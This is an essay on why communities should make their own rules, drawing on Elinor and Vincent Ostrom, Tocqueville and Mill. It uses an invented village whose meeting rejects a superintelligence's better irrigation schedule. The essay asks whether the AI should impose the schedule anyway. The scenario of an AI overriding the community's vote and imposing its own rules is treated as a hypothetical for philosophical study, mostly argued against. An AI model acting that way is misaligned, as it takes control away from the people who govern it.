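# The Value of Communities Making Their Own Rules When AI Could Design Better Ones

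## Self-governing communities and the question a superintelligence raises

Self-governance is a community's capacity to choose the rules it lives under and to change them. Nations can have it, but much of the research concerns smaller groups, such as farmers who share a canal, fishing crews who work the same stretch of coast, and homeowners who need their streets swept. These groups have to decide who takes how much, who does the repairs, and what happens to someone who cheats. They often do this without help from a government.

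A good deal of what scholars know about how communities govern themselves comes from Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, married American political scientists who founded the Workshop in Political Theory and Policy Analysis, a research centre at Indiana University, in 1973. Elinor Ostrom studied how people used shared resources and found many who had kept a resource going for generations under rules they had made. Her findings contradicted the conventional view, which followed the ecologist Garrett Hardin's essay on the "tragedy of the commons", that only private ownership or government control could save a shared pasture or fishery from ruin. This work won her a share of the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics, according to Indiana University's *Remembering Elinor Ostrom* (2024).

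The Ostroms valued self-governance as well as studying it. Allen (2013), in *A Role for Cooperatives in Managing and Governing Common Pool Resources*, calls it the "primary value" of their Workshop. It is less clear what kind of value it has. Both Ostroms drew on Alexis de Tocqueville, the French observer of American democracy in the 1830s, and some of their readers have concluded that it is good in itself for people to make their own rules, whether or not the rules are good.

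The choice of definition can settle that matter too early. In *Self-Governance As Co-Production of Rules*, Tarko adds a second condition to the one above, that the community must also produce outcomes most of its members find desirable. Including good outcomes in the definition rules out asking whether self-governance is worth having when the outcomes are mediocre, a question the first condition alone leaves open.

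### Three levels of choice

An institution, in the Ostroms' sense, is a set of written or unwritten rules about who may, must or must not do what in a given situation, rather than a building or an organisation. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, counts only "working rules", the ones people know, monitor and enforce, so a law that everyone ignores is not part of the institution. Tang and Ostrom, in *The Governance and Management of Irrigation Systems*, describe an irrigation society that a government agency set up in 1978 in the village of Tanrwan, in Bihar, India. Its bylaws closely followed a 42-clause model, but the farmers went on running their channels in ways that had no meaningful relation to the bylaws, so the bylaws were not working rules.

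The Ostroms sort rules, and the choices that produce them, into three levels, which can be illustrated by Raj Kulo, a farmer-run irrigation system in Nepal. Operational choices are day-to-day ones, such as when a farmer draws water, who clears which stretch of canal, and who reports a neighbour for taking water out of turn. Collective choices produce the rules for these activities. In mid-May, all of Raj Kulo's members meet to plan the year's main repairs, go over the accounts, elect new officials if needed, and review the operational rules for the coming season. Constitutional choices, the deepest level, concern who counts as a member and how a meeting can make decisions that bind everyone.

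None of this requires a written constitution. In *Democratic Transformations*, McGinnis and Vincent Ostrom (1999) point out that communities more often rely on informal understandings about how they decide things. They also prefer the term "arenas" to "levels", because the same people can act in all three. A farmer who votes in May to shorten everyone's turn and waits for her own turn in June has moved from one arena to another.

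The distinction matters because an outsider can take over one level and leave another alone. People with no authority over their own rules, Elinor Ostrom wrote, are "stuck in a single-tier world", where the best they can do is choose a strategy within the rules they have. An excellent rule that the village had no power to refuse or amend would leave the farmers in that position just as surely as a bad one. (*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) now borrows the same three levels for rules among AI agents. That is a different problem, since there the AI systems are the ones who live under the rules.)

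### An invented village

A hypothetical village has 100 households on a single canal. Without a water rule, households near the head of the canal take what they like, those at the tail go short, and the average harvest is 40 sacks per household per year. Over many seasons, the village meeting has worked out a rotation for sharing the water. If every household obeys it, the average is 80 sacks.

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best human judgement in nearly every field, here including the design of institutions. It could study the soil, the slope, the flow of the canal and the needs of each crop, and work out a different schedule. If every household obeyed the new schedule, the average would be 100 sacks, a difference of 2,000 sacks a year across the village. The rotation is a local rule, made by the community that lives under it, while the new schedule is a designed rule,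 worked out for the community by the superintelligence.

The superintelligence explains its schedule to the village meeting, which asks questions and votes to keep the rotation. If the meeting had adopted the schedule, there would be little to argue about, because the village would still be choosing its own rules and could change its mind next May. Since it did not, the superintelligence can either impose the schedule or defer. Deferring means leaving a community's rule in force when one has the power to replace it and thinks another rule is better. An AI that could not impose its schedule, or that had come to prefer the rotation, would not be deferring.

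Elinor Ostrom expected shortfalls of this kind. She strongly doubted that people who had governed their own irrigation systems, forests and pastures for a century or more, in one case for over a thousand years, had found optimal solutions. Ostrom (2011), in *Lecture I. Frameworks, Lecture II. Analyzing One-Hundred-Year-Old Irrigation Puzzles*, says that in the field she normally cannot tell whether people are at 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the best possible outcome. In the laboratory, where an experimenter can calculate the best outcome, groups that devised their own harvesting and monitoring rules came close to it. But a laboratory resource is far simpler than a canal across mixed soils, so the result does not rule out a gap of a fifth in a real village.

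### What "worse" can mean

On the figures so far, the rotation is worse than the designed rule, assuming everybody obeys. Tang and Ostrom describe three decades of large irrigation projects that looked outstanding in the planning documents but cost more and delivered less than the planners had promised. In Tanrwan, the agency made the farmers adopt an official rotation that suited neither the terrain nor the soil. The officials had little motive to release the water on schedule, and illegal diversions upstream made deliveries unreliable.

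A rule that would produce more if everyone obeyed it can produce less in practice because fewer people obey it. Suppose the invented village's harvest rises linearly with the share of households that obey. Each additional tenth of households that obeys adds 4 sacks to the average harvest under the rotation and 6 under the designed rule. If every household keeps to the rotation but only half would keep to the designed rule, the rotation yields 80 sacks and the designed rule 70. Even a superintelligence that cared only about the harvest would then keep the rotation.

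Compliance seems to go with local rule-making. Tang and Ostrom looked at case studies of fourteen irrigation systems in which a government agency ran the main works. In eight, the farmers also had their own organisation to make rules for their part of the system, and six of those eight had both good compliance and adequate maintenance. None of the other six systems had both. But fourteen cases is a small sample, and the farmers' organisations weren't assigned at random. In one Thai project, an organisation failed to attract members because river floods already brought its farmers enough water. Elsewhere in the same project, farmers with porous soil and no other source of water mostly kept to the schedule and cleared their ditches. Some of the difference between systems may therefore be due to how much the farmers needed the canal.

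Running a rule also takes work, which the written rule seldom shows. Tang and Ostrom found seven cases where every farmer owed the same amount of maintenance work, and four where each owed work in proportion to the water he got. The work averaged only 2.3 days per person a year under the equal rule, against 17.7 days under the proportional one. They tentatively suggest that when the work is light, counting and recording everyone's share is more trouble than it is worth. An outsider might mistake the equal rule for a crude one because the proportional rule sounds fairer.

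A rule may also be worse only by a standard the community does not share. McGinnis (2020), in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, notes that either participants or outside observers may do the judging, and his criteria include efficiency, fairness, accountability, resilience to shocks and fit with the community's moral values. Suppose the designed rule reached its average of 100 sacks by giving half the households 130 and the other half 70, while the rotation gave everyone 80. A village that cared most about its worst-off households would be right, by its own standard, to prefer the rotation. The superintelligence would have solved the wrong problem, and the remedy would be to design a rule for what the village wants.

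### The hard case

A hard case is a local rule that is still worse than the designed one by the community's own standard after compliance and all other effects are counted. In the invented village, this would mean that every household obeys either rule and the designed rule spreads its 100 sacks as evenly as the rotation spreads its 80. The rotation would still be worse after the superintelligence had counted the hours people spend at meetings, the skills and trust they gain there, the quarrels, the pleasure some of them take in running things, and the consequences for later years and for neighbouring villages.

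"The community's own standard" means the villagers' view of what a water rule is for. It has to exclude the mere fact that they made the rule. If they could give that fact any weight they liked, their own rule would never have to come out worse, and the hard case would disappear by definition.

The reason for building such an awkward case is the difference between instrumental and intrinsic value. Something has instrumental value because of what it brings about, as exercise does for a person who runs only to stay healthy. It has intrinsic value if it is valuable for its own sake, whatever else it brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) approaches intrinsic value by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it satisfies their needs, and satisfying their needs is good because it pleases them. Perhaps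 being pleased is simply good in itself, in which case it has intrinsic value.

Something has constitutive value when it is valuable as part of a larger good, such as a free or flourishing life. Talking with a friend has constitutive value because it is part of the friendship, and nobody else can do it better on the friends' behalf. The bus ride to the friend's house is a means to the friendship, so a faster bus would be an improvement. If making rules together is part of a free community's life in the way that talking is part of a friendship, then a superintelligence cannot do it for the community, however good its rules are.

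(Some philosophers use "intrinsic" more strictly. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen describe a usage in which intrinsic value depends only on a thing's internal properties, while value for its own sake goes by the name of "final" value. A rule reads the same whoever wrote it, so on that usage the special value of a self-made rule could only be final. The looser usage does no harm provided one remembers that the value, if there is any, lies in the making.)

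In the easier cases, these kinds of value all support the same choice. If the designed rule would fail in practice, a person who thinks self-governance has only instrumental value will keep the rotation, and so will a person who thinks it good in itself, so their choices don't show who is right. The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed to detect intrinsic value by imagining a thing existing "in absolute isolation" and asking whether it would still be good. Rule-making is hard to imagine that way, since a rule has to be about something. The nearest substitute is the hard case, where we count every effect of the village making its own rule and stipulate that the designed rule is still better overall, so any remaining argument for the rotation cannot be that it works better.

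Even then, a person's willingness to defer does not show that self-governance has intrinsic value. Constitutive value would also explain deferring, as would a right to decide, which the villagers might have even if exercising it did no good. Self-governance could also have intrinsic value, but too little to be worth 20 sacks per household. The question is therefore both whether a superintelligence should defer in the hard case and why.

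The question assumes that the superintelligence wants what is good for the village and that its forecast of 100 sacks is correct. Scholars in the Ostroms' tradition often warn against assuming this much. Tarko asks what incentives and knowledge any government has to set up good rules rather than exploitative ones. McGinnis is wary of the word "design" because it suggests that analysts can give communities unbiased advice. Tang and Ostrom report that at Gondalpur in Pakistan, the irrigation department's rotation made no allowance for sandy or high-lying fields, so the farmers ran an informal rotation that gave those fields extra time.

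With any actual AI, doubts about whether it would design good rules might be reason enough for communities to keep making their own. But if the case for self-governance rested entirely on those doubts, it would fail once an AI could design good rules. Assuming from the start that the AI can do so is a way to find out whether there is any other reason for self-governance.

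## Tocqueville and Mill on rule-making as training for citizens

One possible reason for communities to make their own rules is that people learn something by doing so, and what they learn can be worth more than the gain from a better rule. The best-known version of this argument comes from Tocqueville, who toured the United States in 1831. In the first volume of *Democracy in America* (1835), he starts his account of American government with its smallest unit, the New England township.

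A township had two or three thousand inhabitants and no council. The voters met in person, and each spring they elected a few "selectmen", who needed the voters' approval before starting anything new. If the selectmen thought the town should have a school, they called a meeting and explained why, what it would probably cost and where it should go, and the meeting decided each point. Ten citizens who wanted to propose a project could also make the selectmen call a meeting. The town also chose a treasurer, road surveyors, fence-viewers, measurers of timber and many other officers, and it fined people who refused to serve. The state government could require a town to have a school, but the town built it, paid for it and ran it.

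Tocqueville thought this activity taught people how to be free. "Town-meetings are to liberty what primary schools are to science", he wrote, because they bring liberty within ordinary people's reach and show them how to use it. We don't judge a primary school by whether its pupils do sums better than a calculator, and on his view it would be a similar mistake to compare the village's rotation with the designed rule by counting sacks.

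Tocqueville admitted that citizens who governed themselves often did it poorly. Americans neglected the small regulations that made life comfortable in France, and they often gave up on useful projects that needed steady attention. He still believed that citizens as alert as the Americans would do more for the public welfare than a central government could, partly because attending to every detail of a nation's life "exceeds the powers of man." It may not exceed the powers of a superintelligence, which would leave that part of his case without support. But he also wrote that he would prefer the American system for its political advantages even if a remote authority would govern the villages and counties more usefully than their own officers did.

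The advantages Tocqueville had in mind were mostly effects of taking part in public business. Whether or not people obey a rule more readily when they have voted for it, citizens who took part in public business cared about it and helped with it. He had seen the people of one county form committees, unprompted, to catch a man who had committed a serious crime, where Europeans would have looked on. This sounds like a hard case but mostly isn't one, because in a hard case the superintelligence has already taken these effects into account.

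Tocqueville's evidence that townships produced good citizens is weaker than the argument needs. He says that the New Englanders' political education was complete when they first landed, so the town meeting may have been more a result of civic skill than a source of it. He also remarks that people look on a government of their own with "a parental pride", which hides its faults from them. That would help explain why villagers might hear a better schedule at a meeting and vote it down.

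### A mild and protective power

In the first volume of *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville warned about majorities that tyrannise minorities. In the second, published in 1840, he described a gentler danger. He imagined a crowd of people busy with their families and small pleasures, and above them "an immense and tutelary power" that sees to their safety, manages their main concerns, directs their work and divides up their inheritances. All that remains is to spare them "all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living". Its authority would resemble a parent's if it prepared people for adulthood, but it aims to keep them children.

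A benevolent superintelligence that imposed its rules would match much of Tocqueville's picture of mild despotism. It would be gentle, work for people's happiness, and manage details such as whose turn it is to draw water. Tocqueville thought it was worst to lose freedom in small matters, because petty rules cross people every day until they stop using their own will, while obedience on a few great occasions leaves most of life alone. He would not have been reassured by a superintelligence that ran every canal, street and school but left national elections in place. He described people who console themselves that they chose their guardians, and predicted that they would come to choose badly because people who never govern themselves get no practice in judging who should govern them. Villagers in that position could not tell whether the superintelligence should still be in charge.

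Tocqueville's case differs from the villagers' in other ways. The power he describes covers society with uniform rules, while a superintelligence could write a different one for every canal. That power is also "the only arbiter" of people's happiness, whereas in the hard case the villagers' own standard determines what counts as a better rule, and the superintelligence only works out how to meet it. Tocqueville's subjects are strangers to their neighbours, unlike the villagers. He also assumes that the power wants to keep people in childhood. A superintelligence that cared about the villagers might want them to grow up, which would give it a reason of its own to leave them some of the work.

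Tocqueville's warning about dependence applies most directly to AI. He wrote in the first volume that where one authority supplies all the energy, everything sleeps when it sleeps, and the state perishes when it dies. This dependence can develop without anyone seizing power. McGinnis and Ostrom take his "democratic despotism" to mean that citizens, over several generations, neglect the art of politics and turn to the government to solve all their problems. A village could become dependent in this way if its meeting voted for every schedule the superintelligence proposed without reading it.

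### Mill's good despot

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill developed the same worry more fully in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He attacks the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. For the sake of argument, he grants that the despot makes good laws, reforms bad ones and puts the best people in every post. He notes that this would take an all-seeing ruler, and grants that too. Even then, one person of "superhuman mental activity" would be managing the affairs of a passive people.

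Mill's first premise is that people under an absolute ruler are passive by definition, since nobody but the ruler has a say in collective decisions. His second is that hardly anyone thinks a question through when the conclusion will change nothing, so people who cannot affect public business stop thinking about it. They come to know it only as someone who has never handled a tool knows a trade. Mill also argues that feeling depends on action, so people with nothing to do for their country will not care about it, and their concern shrinks to themselves and their families.

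Mill adds the premise that the principal element of good government is "the improvement of the people themselves". A ruler under whom people grow duller and more selfish therefore governs badly, however good the laws are. Without this premise, someone who judged governments only by their laws could accept the rest of Mill's argument and still defend the good despot. Mill also predicts that the good government will not last. He says that two generations of mild rule under Augustus left the Romans without the spirit to resist Tiberius.

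Mill considers whether the despot could avoid the problem by holding his power in reserve, allowing a free press and letting people run their own local affairs. But the public would then form its own opinions, and sooner or later these would conflict with his. He would have to either suppress them or give way and become a constitutional king. Mill makes one exception, for a temporary dictator who uses all his power to remove whatever keeps the nation from being free. The equivalent for a superintelligence might be to end a local strongman's control of the canal and then leave.

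Later in the chapter, Mill explains why a good despot can do more damage to people's initiative than a bad one. Once a bad despot has provided for his own pleasures, he may leave people alone. A good one insists on "making them do their own business in a better way than they themselves know". Mill's example is Colbert, the French minister whose regulations tied manufacturers to fixed processes. The description also closely fits a superintelligence that makes a community follow a better water schedule.

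Mill's historical case is thin. He relies on Greece and Rome, and on sweeping statements about "Oriental" peoples that are prejudice rather than evidence. He bases his praise of Athens largely on the quality of the speeches that orators thought would persuade its citizens. His psychological premises deserve a better test than he gave them.

### The training argument

Tocqueville and Mill share an argument with three premises:

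1. Making and running rules builds people's judgement and public spirit.
2. Judgement and public spirit matter.
3. If a better designer makes the rules, people lose these qualities or never acquire them.

If all three claims are true, imposing a better rule causes a loss that does not show up in the harvest. They do not establish whether that loss outweighs 20 sacks per household.

Researchers have tested premise 1, and the results depend heavily on what people take part in. Mill claimed that any participation is useful, even in the smallest public function, but the evidence on voting alone does not support him. *Is Voting Transformative?* (Holbein, Rangel and colleagues, 2023) studied young Americans with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off who should otherwise be alike. It also pooled the existing studies that had separated the effect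 of voting from the effect of being the sort of person who votes. People induced to vote were "(precisely) no different" from similar people who had not been induced. "Precisely" means that the estimates were close to zero, not merely too noisy to show a change.

A philosophy paper, *Can Voting Make You Intellectually Vicious?* (2026), goes further and argues that voting in a large state trains people in negligence. People acquire virtues by practice, the argument runs, and most will only practise where it pays. A responsible voter needs good reason to believe that their choice serves the common good at least as well as the alternatives. Getting that far takes at least 100 hours of study, by one estimate that the paper cites. The expected benefit of voting is

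EU = Bp − OC

where B is what the voter gains if the preferred side wins, p is the chance that one vote decides the election, and OC is what the voter gives up in order to vote, preparation included. In a close American national election, p is at best about 1 in 10 million. If a voter's time is worth $20 an hour, 100 hours cost $2,000, and B would have to exceed $20 billion before a purely self-interested voter had reason to prepare. Most people do not prepare, and each election gives them more practice in voting carelessly.

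The paper contrasts this with a village of 250 people who vote on matters such as how to share water, and who learn most of what they need to know from daily life. The same formula gives a very different result for the invented village. If each of its 100 households has one vote, and each of the other 99 is equally likely to vote either way, a single vote decides the matter about 8 percent of the time. When two proposals differ by 20 sacks a year per household, voting for the better one is therefore worth about 1.6 sacks a year to the household casting the vote. That would justify an evening's thought, although the figure falls quickly when one side is clearly ahead.

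The poor results for voting therefore damage Tocqueville's argument less than they seem to. He thought people learned to be citizens by taking part in township government, and he said that the "rare and brief exercise" of choosing rulers would not stop people from losing the ability to think and act for themselves.

### What people learn from taking part

Working through a problem with others seems to do more for people than voting. Theuwis, van Ham and Jacobs pooled 100 quantitative studies, published between 1980 and 2020, of how taking part in new forms of democratic decision-making affects citizens. Most of the research concerned mini-publics, in which a small group of ordinary citizens, usually picked by lot, studies an issue and discusses it. These improved participants' political knowledge, their reasoning skills and their confidence that they could handle politics. The closest match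 to village rule-making is probably what the researchers call participatory processes, where participants gained in knowledge and political attitudes but not in confidence. There were too few studies of these processes to be sure of any of those results.

A lottery also gives researchers a fair comparison group, since only chance separates the people chosen from those who weren't. *The Effects of Participatory Democracy on Political Attitudes* used the lottery for Lisbon's citizens' assembly this way. After two full days of sessions, participants knew more about politics and had more faith that the political system responds to citizens. The study found no sign that they trusted institutions more or were better at recognising how hard it is to make policy. The last result is discouraging, because that difficulty is one of the first things we would hope rule-makers learn about.

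It is also unclear how long the gains last. *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, a systematic review, notes that the evidence for changes in participants comes from surveys taken before and just after a mini-public, and it calls the evidence for most effects on their wider lives as citizens "tentative". Michels (2011), in *Innovations in Democratic Governance*, adds that the benefits reach only participants, who are often few. This limit is serious for a city but much less so for a village where every household can come to the meeting.

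The experiment most like a village meeting took place in a Chinese garment factory. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the psychologists Sherry Wu and Elizabeth Levy Paluck enlisted more than 1,750 workers for six weeks. Some work groups kept their usual 20-minute weekly meeting, in which a supervisor lectured them and handed out targets. In other, randomly chosen groups, the supervisor stepped aside and the workers discussed their own problems, ideas and goals. A month after the meetings ended, these workers were less authoritarian and less inclined to believe that the world is just, and they reported participating more outside work. In *Q&A with Members*, an interview published by the governance research network EGAP, Wu said that a smaller experiment with staff at an American university produced very similar but noisier estimates of the effects on attitudes.

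It is striking that meetings totaling two hours changed anything. But the researchers measured only workers' readiness to question authority, which can grow without workers getting any better at designing a water rule. The support for Premise 1 is strongest for small groups discussing matters close to them, and mostly concerns knowledge and attitudes over days or weeks. Tocqueville and Mill were writing about habits that take generations to form, so a two-day assembly can neither confirm nor refute their claims.

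### Whether a better designer wastes the skills

Premise 3 has less support. Tocqueville describes parts of Europe where villagers regard their street and their church as the property of "a powerful stranger whom he calls the Government", and wait for help even when their own children are in danger. But those places differed from New England in many ways other than who made the rules, so their passivity may have had other causes. Mill argued that people do not think hard when their thinking has no outward effect, but many people study chess for years without expecting it to have one.

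A superintelligence that weighed each takeover of the villagers' rules separately would undercount the damage, because many small losses of practice would add up to a large one. If it ran only their canal, the villagers would lose little practice, since they could still govern their school and their football club. But it could presumably design better rules for those too, and whatever justified taking over the canal would justify taking over each of them in turn.

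It might instead offer training without power, such as a simulated canal on which villagers could try out rules, much as pilots use flight simulators. Mill's remarks on education suggest that if the simulator worked, the villagers would ask for control of the real canal back. He thought that any education that aims to make people more than machines eventually leads them to claim control of their own affairs.

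### What the training is for

A superintelligence challenges premise 2 the most. Judgement and public spirit matter to people who have to govern themselves, but if the superintelligence will always govern well, the villagers will never have to, and training them for it seems pointless. Mill's argument is vulnerable here because many of the harms he predicts, such as conquest and the rise of a tyrant like Tiberius, come about when a ruler weakens or a worse one succeeds him. A ruler that never died or deteriorated would prevent them.

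One reply is that training has instrumental value because nobody can be sure the superintelligence will always be available and work properly. It might break down, its owners might withdraw it, or somebody might tamper with it, and villagers who had kept their skills could then take over.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the superintelligence imposes its schedule, the villagers forget how to run a rotation, and the superintelligence then stops working. The average harvest drops to 40 sacks per household for the 20 years it takes the village to work out a rotation again. Had the village kept its old rotation, each household would have harvested 80 sacks a year, so each loses 800 sacks over that time. The designed schedule had added 20 sacks a year, so it must run for 40 years to make up that loss. If the superintelligence fails sooner, the villagers would have done better to keep their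 rotation. Nobody could promise that any AI that exists now would work well for 40 years, so in practice this is a strong argument.

This reply justifies less self-governance than it first seems to. The village could run the canal under its own rotation one year in ten, and each household would then lose an average of 2 sacks a year instead of 20. Some villagers would also need to be able to notice if the superintelligence began to govern badly, which probably takes more regular practice but perhaps not control of every rule. And in a hard case, the superintelligence has already counted the rotation's value as insurance, so this reply gives it no reason to defer.

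A different reply is that exercising judgement together is valuable in itself, as part of a good life. Someone who learns the violin because she wants to play is not wasting her time just because recordings of better violinists exist. Tocqueville and Mill both lean this way at times. Tocqueville complains that the mild power gradually "robs a man of all the uses of himself", and Mill calls the active, self-helping character "intrinsically the best" as well as the most useful. *Can Voting Make You Intellectually Vicious?* notes that many philosophers count the intellectual virtues as part of human flourishing. If this view is right, comparing a village meeting to a primary school is misleading, because the villagers are already doing what matters rather than preparing for it.

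This reply does reach the hard case, because making a rule is not one of the effects of making it.

Still, people exercise judgement in many ways, including raising children and running a choir, so the reply works only if governing offers something these do not. Mill's account of juries and parish offices suggests that it might be the need to weigh interests other than one's own and to settle conflicting claims by something other than private preference. A farmer at the head of the canal does this when she has to explain to the farmers at the tail why she should draw water first. Choirs have disputes too, but the farmers' harvests depend on how theirs are settled.

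Some villagers would rather go fishing than help make the rules. Mill had little patience with such people. He attributed most apparent contentment to laziness mixed with envy, and supported this with more generalisations about the character of nations. His argument without them does not show that a quiet private life is worse. Governing may be part of a good life for many people but not for others. If so, the strength of this reply depends on how many of the villagers care about governing.

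The reply doesn't obviously favour the rotation either. Good judgement includes recognising when somebody else has a better idea. A meeting that studied the schedule would have exercised as much judgement by adopting it as by refusing it, while a meeting that rejected it unread would have exercised hardly any. If exercising judgement is what matters, the villagers need their decision to take effect, whichever way it goes. A superintelligence that imposed its schedule after losing the vote would take that away from them, however carefully it had listened.

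## The Ostroms' case for rules made by those who live under them

The Ostroms shared Tocqueville's fear that people who leave their common affairs to a distant authority will forget how to manage them. They also had evidence he lacked, from the years they and their colleagues spent recording the rules that fishing crews, herders and irrigators actually use. Elinor Ostrom's *Crowding out Citizenship* (2000) combines the fear with the evidence.

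Elinor Ostrom was arguing against a theory that the economist Mancur Olson published in 1965. Olson held that, except in small groups, self-interested people will not contribute to a common good unless someone compels them or offers them a special reward. Proposing a rule that makes everyone contribute does not solve the problem. Writing and enforcing the rule takes work, and everyone benefits whether or not they help, so nobody has a reason to do it. If Olson was right, a village on a canal needs an outsider to make its rules.

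Ostrom replied that people cooperate where the theory predicts they won't. In laboratory games where each player can keep some money or put it towards something that benefits the whole group, between 40 and 60 percent of players contribute in a single round. Players also spend their own money to fine those who contribute nothing. She concluded that many people are "conditional cooperators", who do their share as long as others do. This shows that communities can make and enforce rules, but not that they should turn down someone who offers to make better ones.

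### What expert policy tells citizens

Ostrom thought that governments acting on Olson's theory were giving their citizens two "devastating messages". One was that ordinary people pursue only their own short-term interests, so officials must steer them with rewards and penalties. The other was that citizens lack the knowledge and skill to design institutions, so they should vote every few years and leave the rest to experts.

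Ostrom objected that the message about selfishness can be self-fulfilling. Crowding out occurs when outsiders take over a task through rules or incentives and so weaken people's own motives or abilities. Her most striking example is a survey by the economists Frey and Oberholzer-Gee in a region of Switzerland where officials were looking for a place to store nuclear waste. The researchers asked residents whether they would accept the facility in their own community, and 50.8 percent said yes. When asked whether they would accept it if parliament paid substantial compensation to everyone in the community, only 24.6 percent of the same people said yes.

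The survey is weaker evidence about rules than about money. Its respondents answered questions rather than voting on a real site, and the questions differed in the payment offered, not in who had made the decision. To connect the result to outside control in general, Ostrom relied on psychological research. Frey and Jegen concluded in a review that outside interventions weaken people's own motives when seen as controlling and strengthen them when seen as supportive. An analysis of 128 laboratory studies found that tangible rewards tend to reduce people's interest in doing a task for its own sake. The researchers thought that rewards stop people from taking responsibility for motivating themselves.

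The message about incompetence also stops citizens from learning, because if they believe that each problem has one best solution and that the experts know it, they stop trying out solutions of their own. Ostrom also thought that officials who believed this had done great practical damage. In many countries, national agencies took over forests, fisheries and pastures that villages had managed for centuries, but the agencies were too weak, and often too corrupt, to police them. The government owned these resources on paper, but in practice anyone could take what they liked.

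### Too many rules to survey

Ostrom rejected the message about incompetence mainly because communities had come up with such a variety of rules. She and her colleagues had identified 27 kinds of boundary rule, which settle who may use a resource, and over 100 kinds of authority rule, which settle what each user may take from it. Many of the authority rules limit when, where or with what equipment people may take something, but not how much. These rules make cheating easy to see, though they can look crude to an outsider. Anyone walking along a canal can see whether a neighbour's gate is open on the wrong day, while measuring how much water went through it is difficult. This visibility helps because people are readier to obey a rule when they can see others obeying it.

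Rules also change one another's effects. *Elinor Ostrom on choice, collective action and rationality* (Lewis and Petersen, 2023) explains that a rule about who may use a resource affects how easy it is to watch and punish the users, and therefore which other rules will suit them. So testing rules one at a time and then combining the best ones does not work. If a community can adopt any selection of the 27 boundary rules, it has about 134 million selections to choose from, and authority rules add more.

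Ostrom concluded that nobody, including scientifically trained staff, can analyse every possible combination of rules. Every policy is therefore an experiment that may fail, and rules that work for lobster may be disastrous for deep-sea fish. She wanted many communities to try different rules so that some would find good ones and others could learn from them. This requires a polycentric system, in which many decision-making centres have their own authority rather than authority delegated by one centre. She wanted some of these centres to be large, because small ones left to themselves can become "small-scale tyrannies".

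### Citizens as makers of institutions

Vincent Ostrom arrived at a similar view by asking what the word "democracy" means. It implies that the people govern, but the people are not the government, and *The Meaning of American Federalism* (V. Ostrom 1991) calls voting "a very slender thread" for connecting the two. For the people to really govern, they must do much more than vote.

In his lecture *Citizen-Sovereigns* (2006), Vincent Ostrom starts from a question Alexander Hamilton put to the people of New York in 1787. Can societies establish good government "from reflection and choice", or must they always depend on "accident and force"? Ostrom thought they could establish it by reflection and choice only if ordinary citizens did much of the reflecting and choosing. This means noticing a problem, discussing what kind of problem it is and who shares it, looking for a fair and workable remedy,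 setting up a public body to carry it out, and monitoring that body. He called this work "artisanship" because he thought of rules as things people make, using what they know, for their own purposes.

His main American example concerns the party bosses who came to control many governments in the late nineteenth century. State legislatures wrote a separate charter for each city, which gave the bosses plenty of opportunities. Reformers changed the state constitutions so that cities could write their own charters, and voters had to approve public debt and could propose amendments. Ostrom says that boss rule no longer prevailed by the 1910s. That overstates the change, since a party machine was still running Chicago decades later. But he admired the citizens for changing the rules about who could make rules, rather than simply replacing bad rulers with good ones.

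The comparison with craft does not settle much by itself, since a fishing crew has no reason to prefer a leaky boat just because they built it. Another of the Ostroms' ideas, co-production, seems to give citizens a more necessary role. Aligica and Boettke (2010), in *The Two Social Philosophies of Ostroms' Institutionalism*, describe how the couple noticed, while studying public services, that many services fail unless their users help produce them; a teacher, for example, can't educate a pupil who won't study.

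Tarko applies the idea to rules. He thinks citizens help produce the rules they live under, so it is a mistake to picture the government as a firm and citizens as its customers. Citizens also differ from a firm's employees, who make things for other people and so need a manager to watch for slackers. Farmers who maintain a canal use the water themselves, so they have a reason to watch one another, although some will still be tempted to let their neighbours do the digging.

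Co-production explains why a superintelligence could not supply a village with a working rule the way a factory supplies it with a pump. A rotation exists only as long as farmers wait their turn, remind each other whose turn it is, and complain when someone jumps the queue. This is a reason for the villagers to help run the rule, but they could do that even if somebody else had written it, just as pupils can study a syllabus they didn't write.

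### Whether the Ostroms thought rule-making good in itself

Allen calls self-governance the Workshop's "primary value". "Primary" describes only how important a value is, though her phrase sounds like a claim that self-governance is intrinsically valuable. A doctor might call clean water the primary value in public health without thinking it good for its own sake. Tarko clearly has instrumental value in mind, since he says self-governance is valuable because it produces a system that best satisfies people's preferences, including their preferences about what kind of society to live in.

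Allen's example of Lakewood, a housing development in southern California, fits both readings. When Long Beach proposed to annex the development, residents expected much higher property taxes and a loss of authority over their community. They incorporated as a small city instead and paid Los Angeles County for services such as policing, fire protection and road repair. Vincent Ostrom studied the case with two colleagues, and Allen says their work stressed standards other than economic efficiency, such as whether residents had a voice. But the residents wanted both to avoid higher taxes and to keep their authority, so the case can't show which mattered more to them or to Ostrom.

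Other passages support Allen's reading. Elinor Ostrom remarks that people in their role as citizens are not "someone else's employees or agents", a point about their standing that holds whatever the results. Vincent Ostrom told Aligica in *Rethinking Institutional Analysis* (2003) that choices about institutions have to meet the requirements of liberty and justice as well as efficiency. Lewis and Petersen quote a 1997 book in which he denies that "maximising utility" applies to constitutional choice as it might to choosing between similar goods. He thought that people founding a community make a covenant, an open-ended moral commitment to take each other's interests into account. This view is hard to reconcile with treating preference satisfaction as the only standard.

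According to *Constitutional Artisans*, a study of Vincent Ostrom and the economist James Buchanan, Ostrom drew on rational choice theory in the 1960s and 1970s and became increasingly critical of using it to explain constitutional decisions only from the mid-to-late 1990s. Tarko's reading therefore fits Ostrom's earlier work better than his later work.

It also suits Elinor Ostrom better than it suits her husband. When she sums up what is wrong with crowding out citizenship, she names two bad effects, that it wastes human and material resources and that it endangers democratic institutions over time. In her own interview with Aligica, she recommends helping local people to organise themselves because this may solve resource problems more successfully than "theoretically optimal institutional arrangements". Lewis and Petersen find that she kept treating people as pursuing their own goals,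 broadly understood. To represent a farmer's pride in waiting his turn, for instance, she would add an amount to his payoff. This was a way to explain behaviour, and someone who uses it could still believe that self-governance has a value no payoff captures, but she doesn't say so in these works.

(Her frequent use of the word "intrinsic" can mislead here. Someone has an intrinsic motive if they want to do a thing for its own sake. People can have intrinsic motives for collecting bottle tops, and it does not follow that a world with more bottle-top collections is better.)

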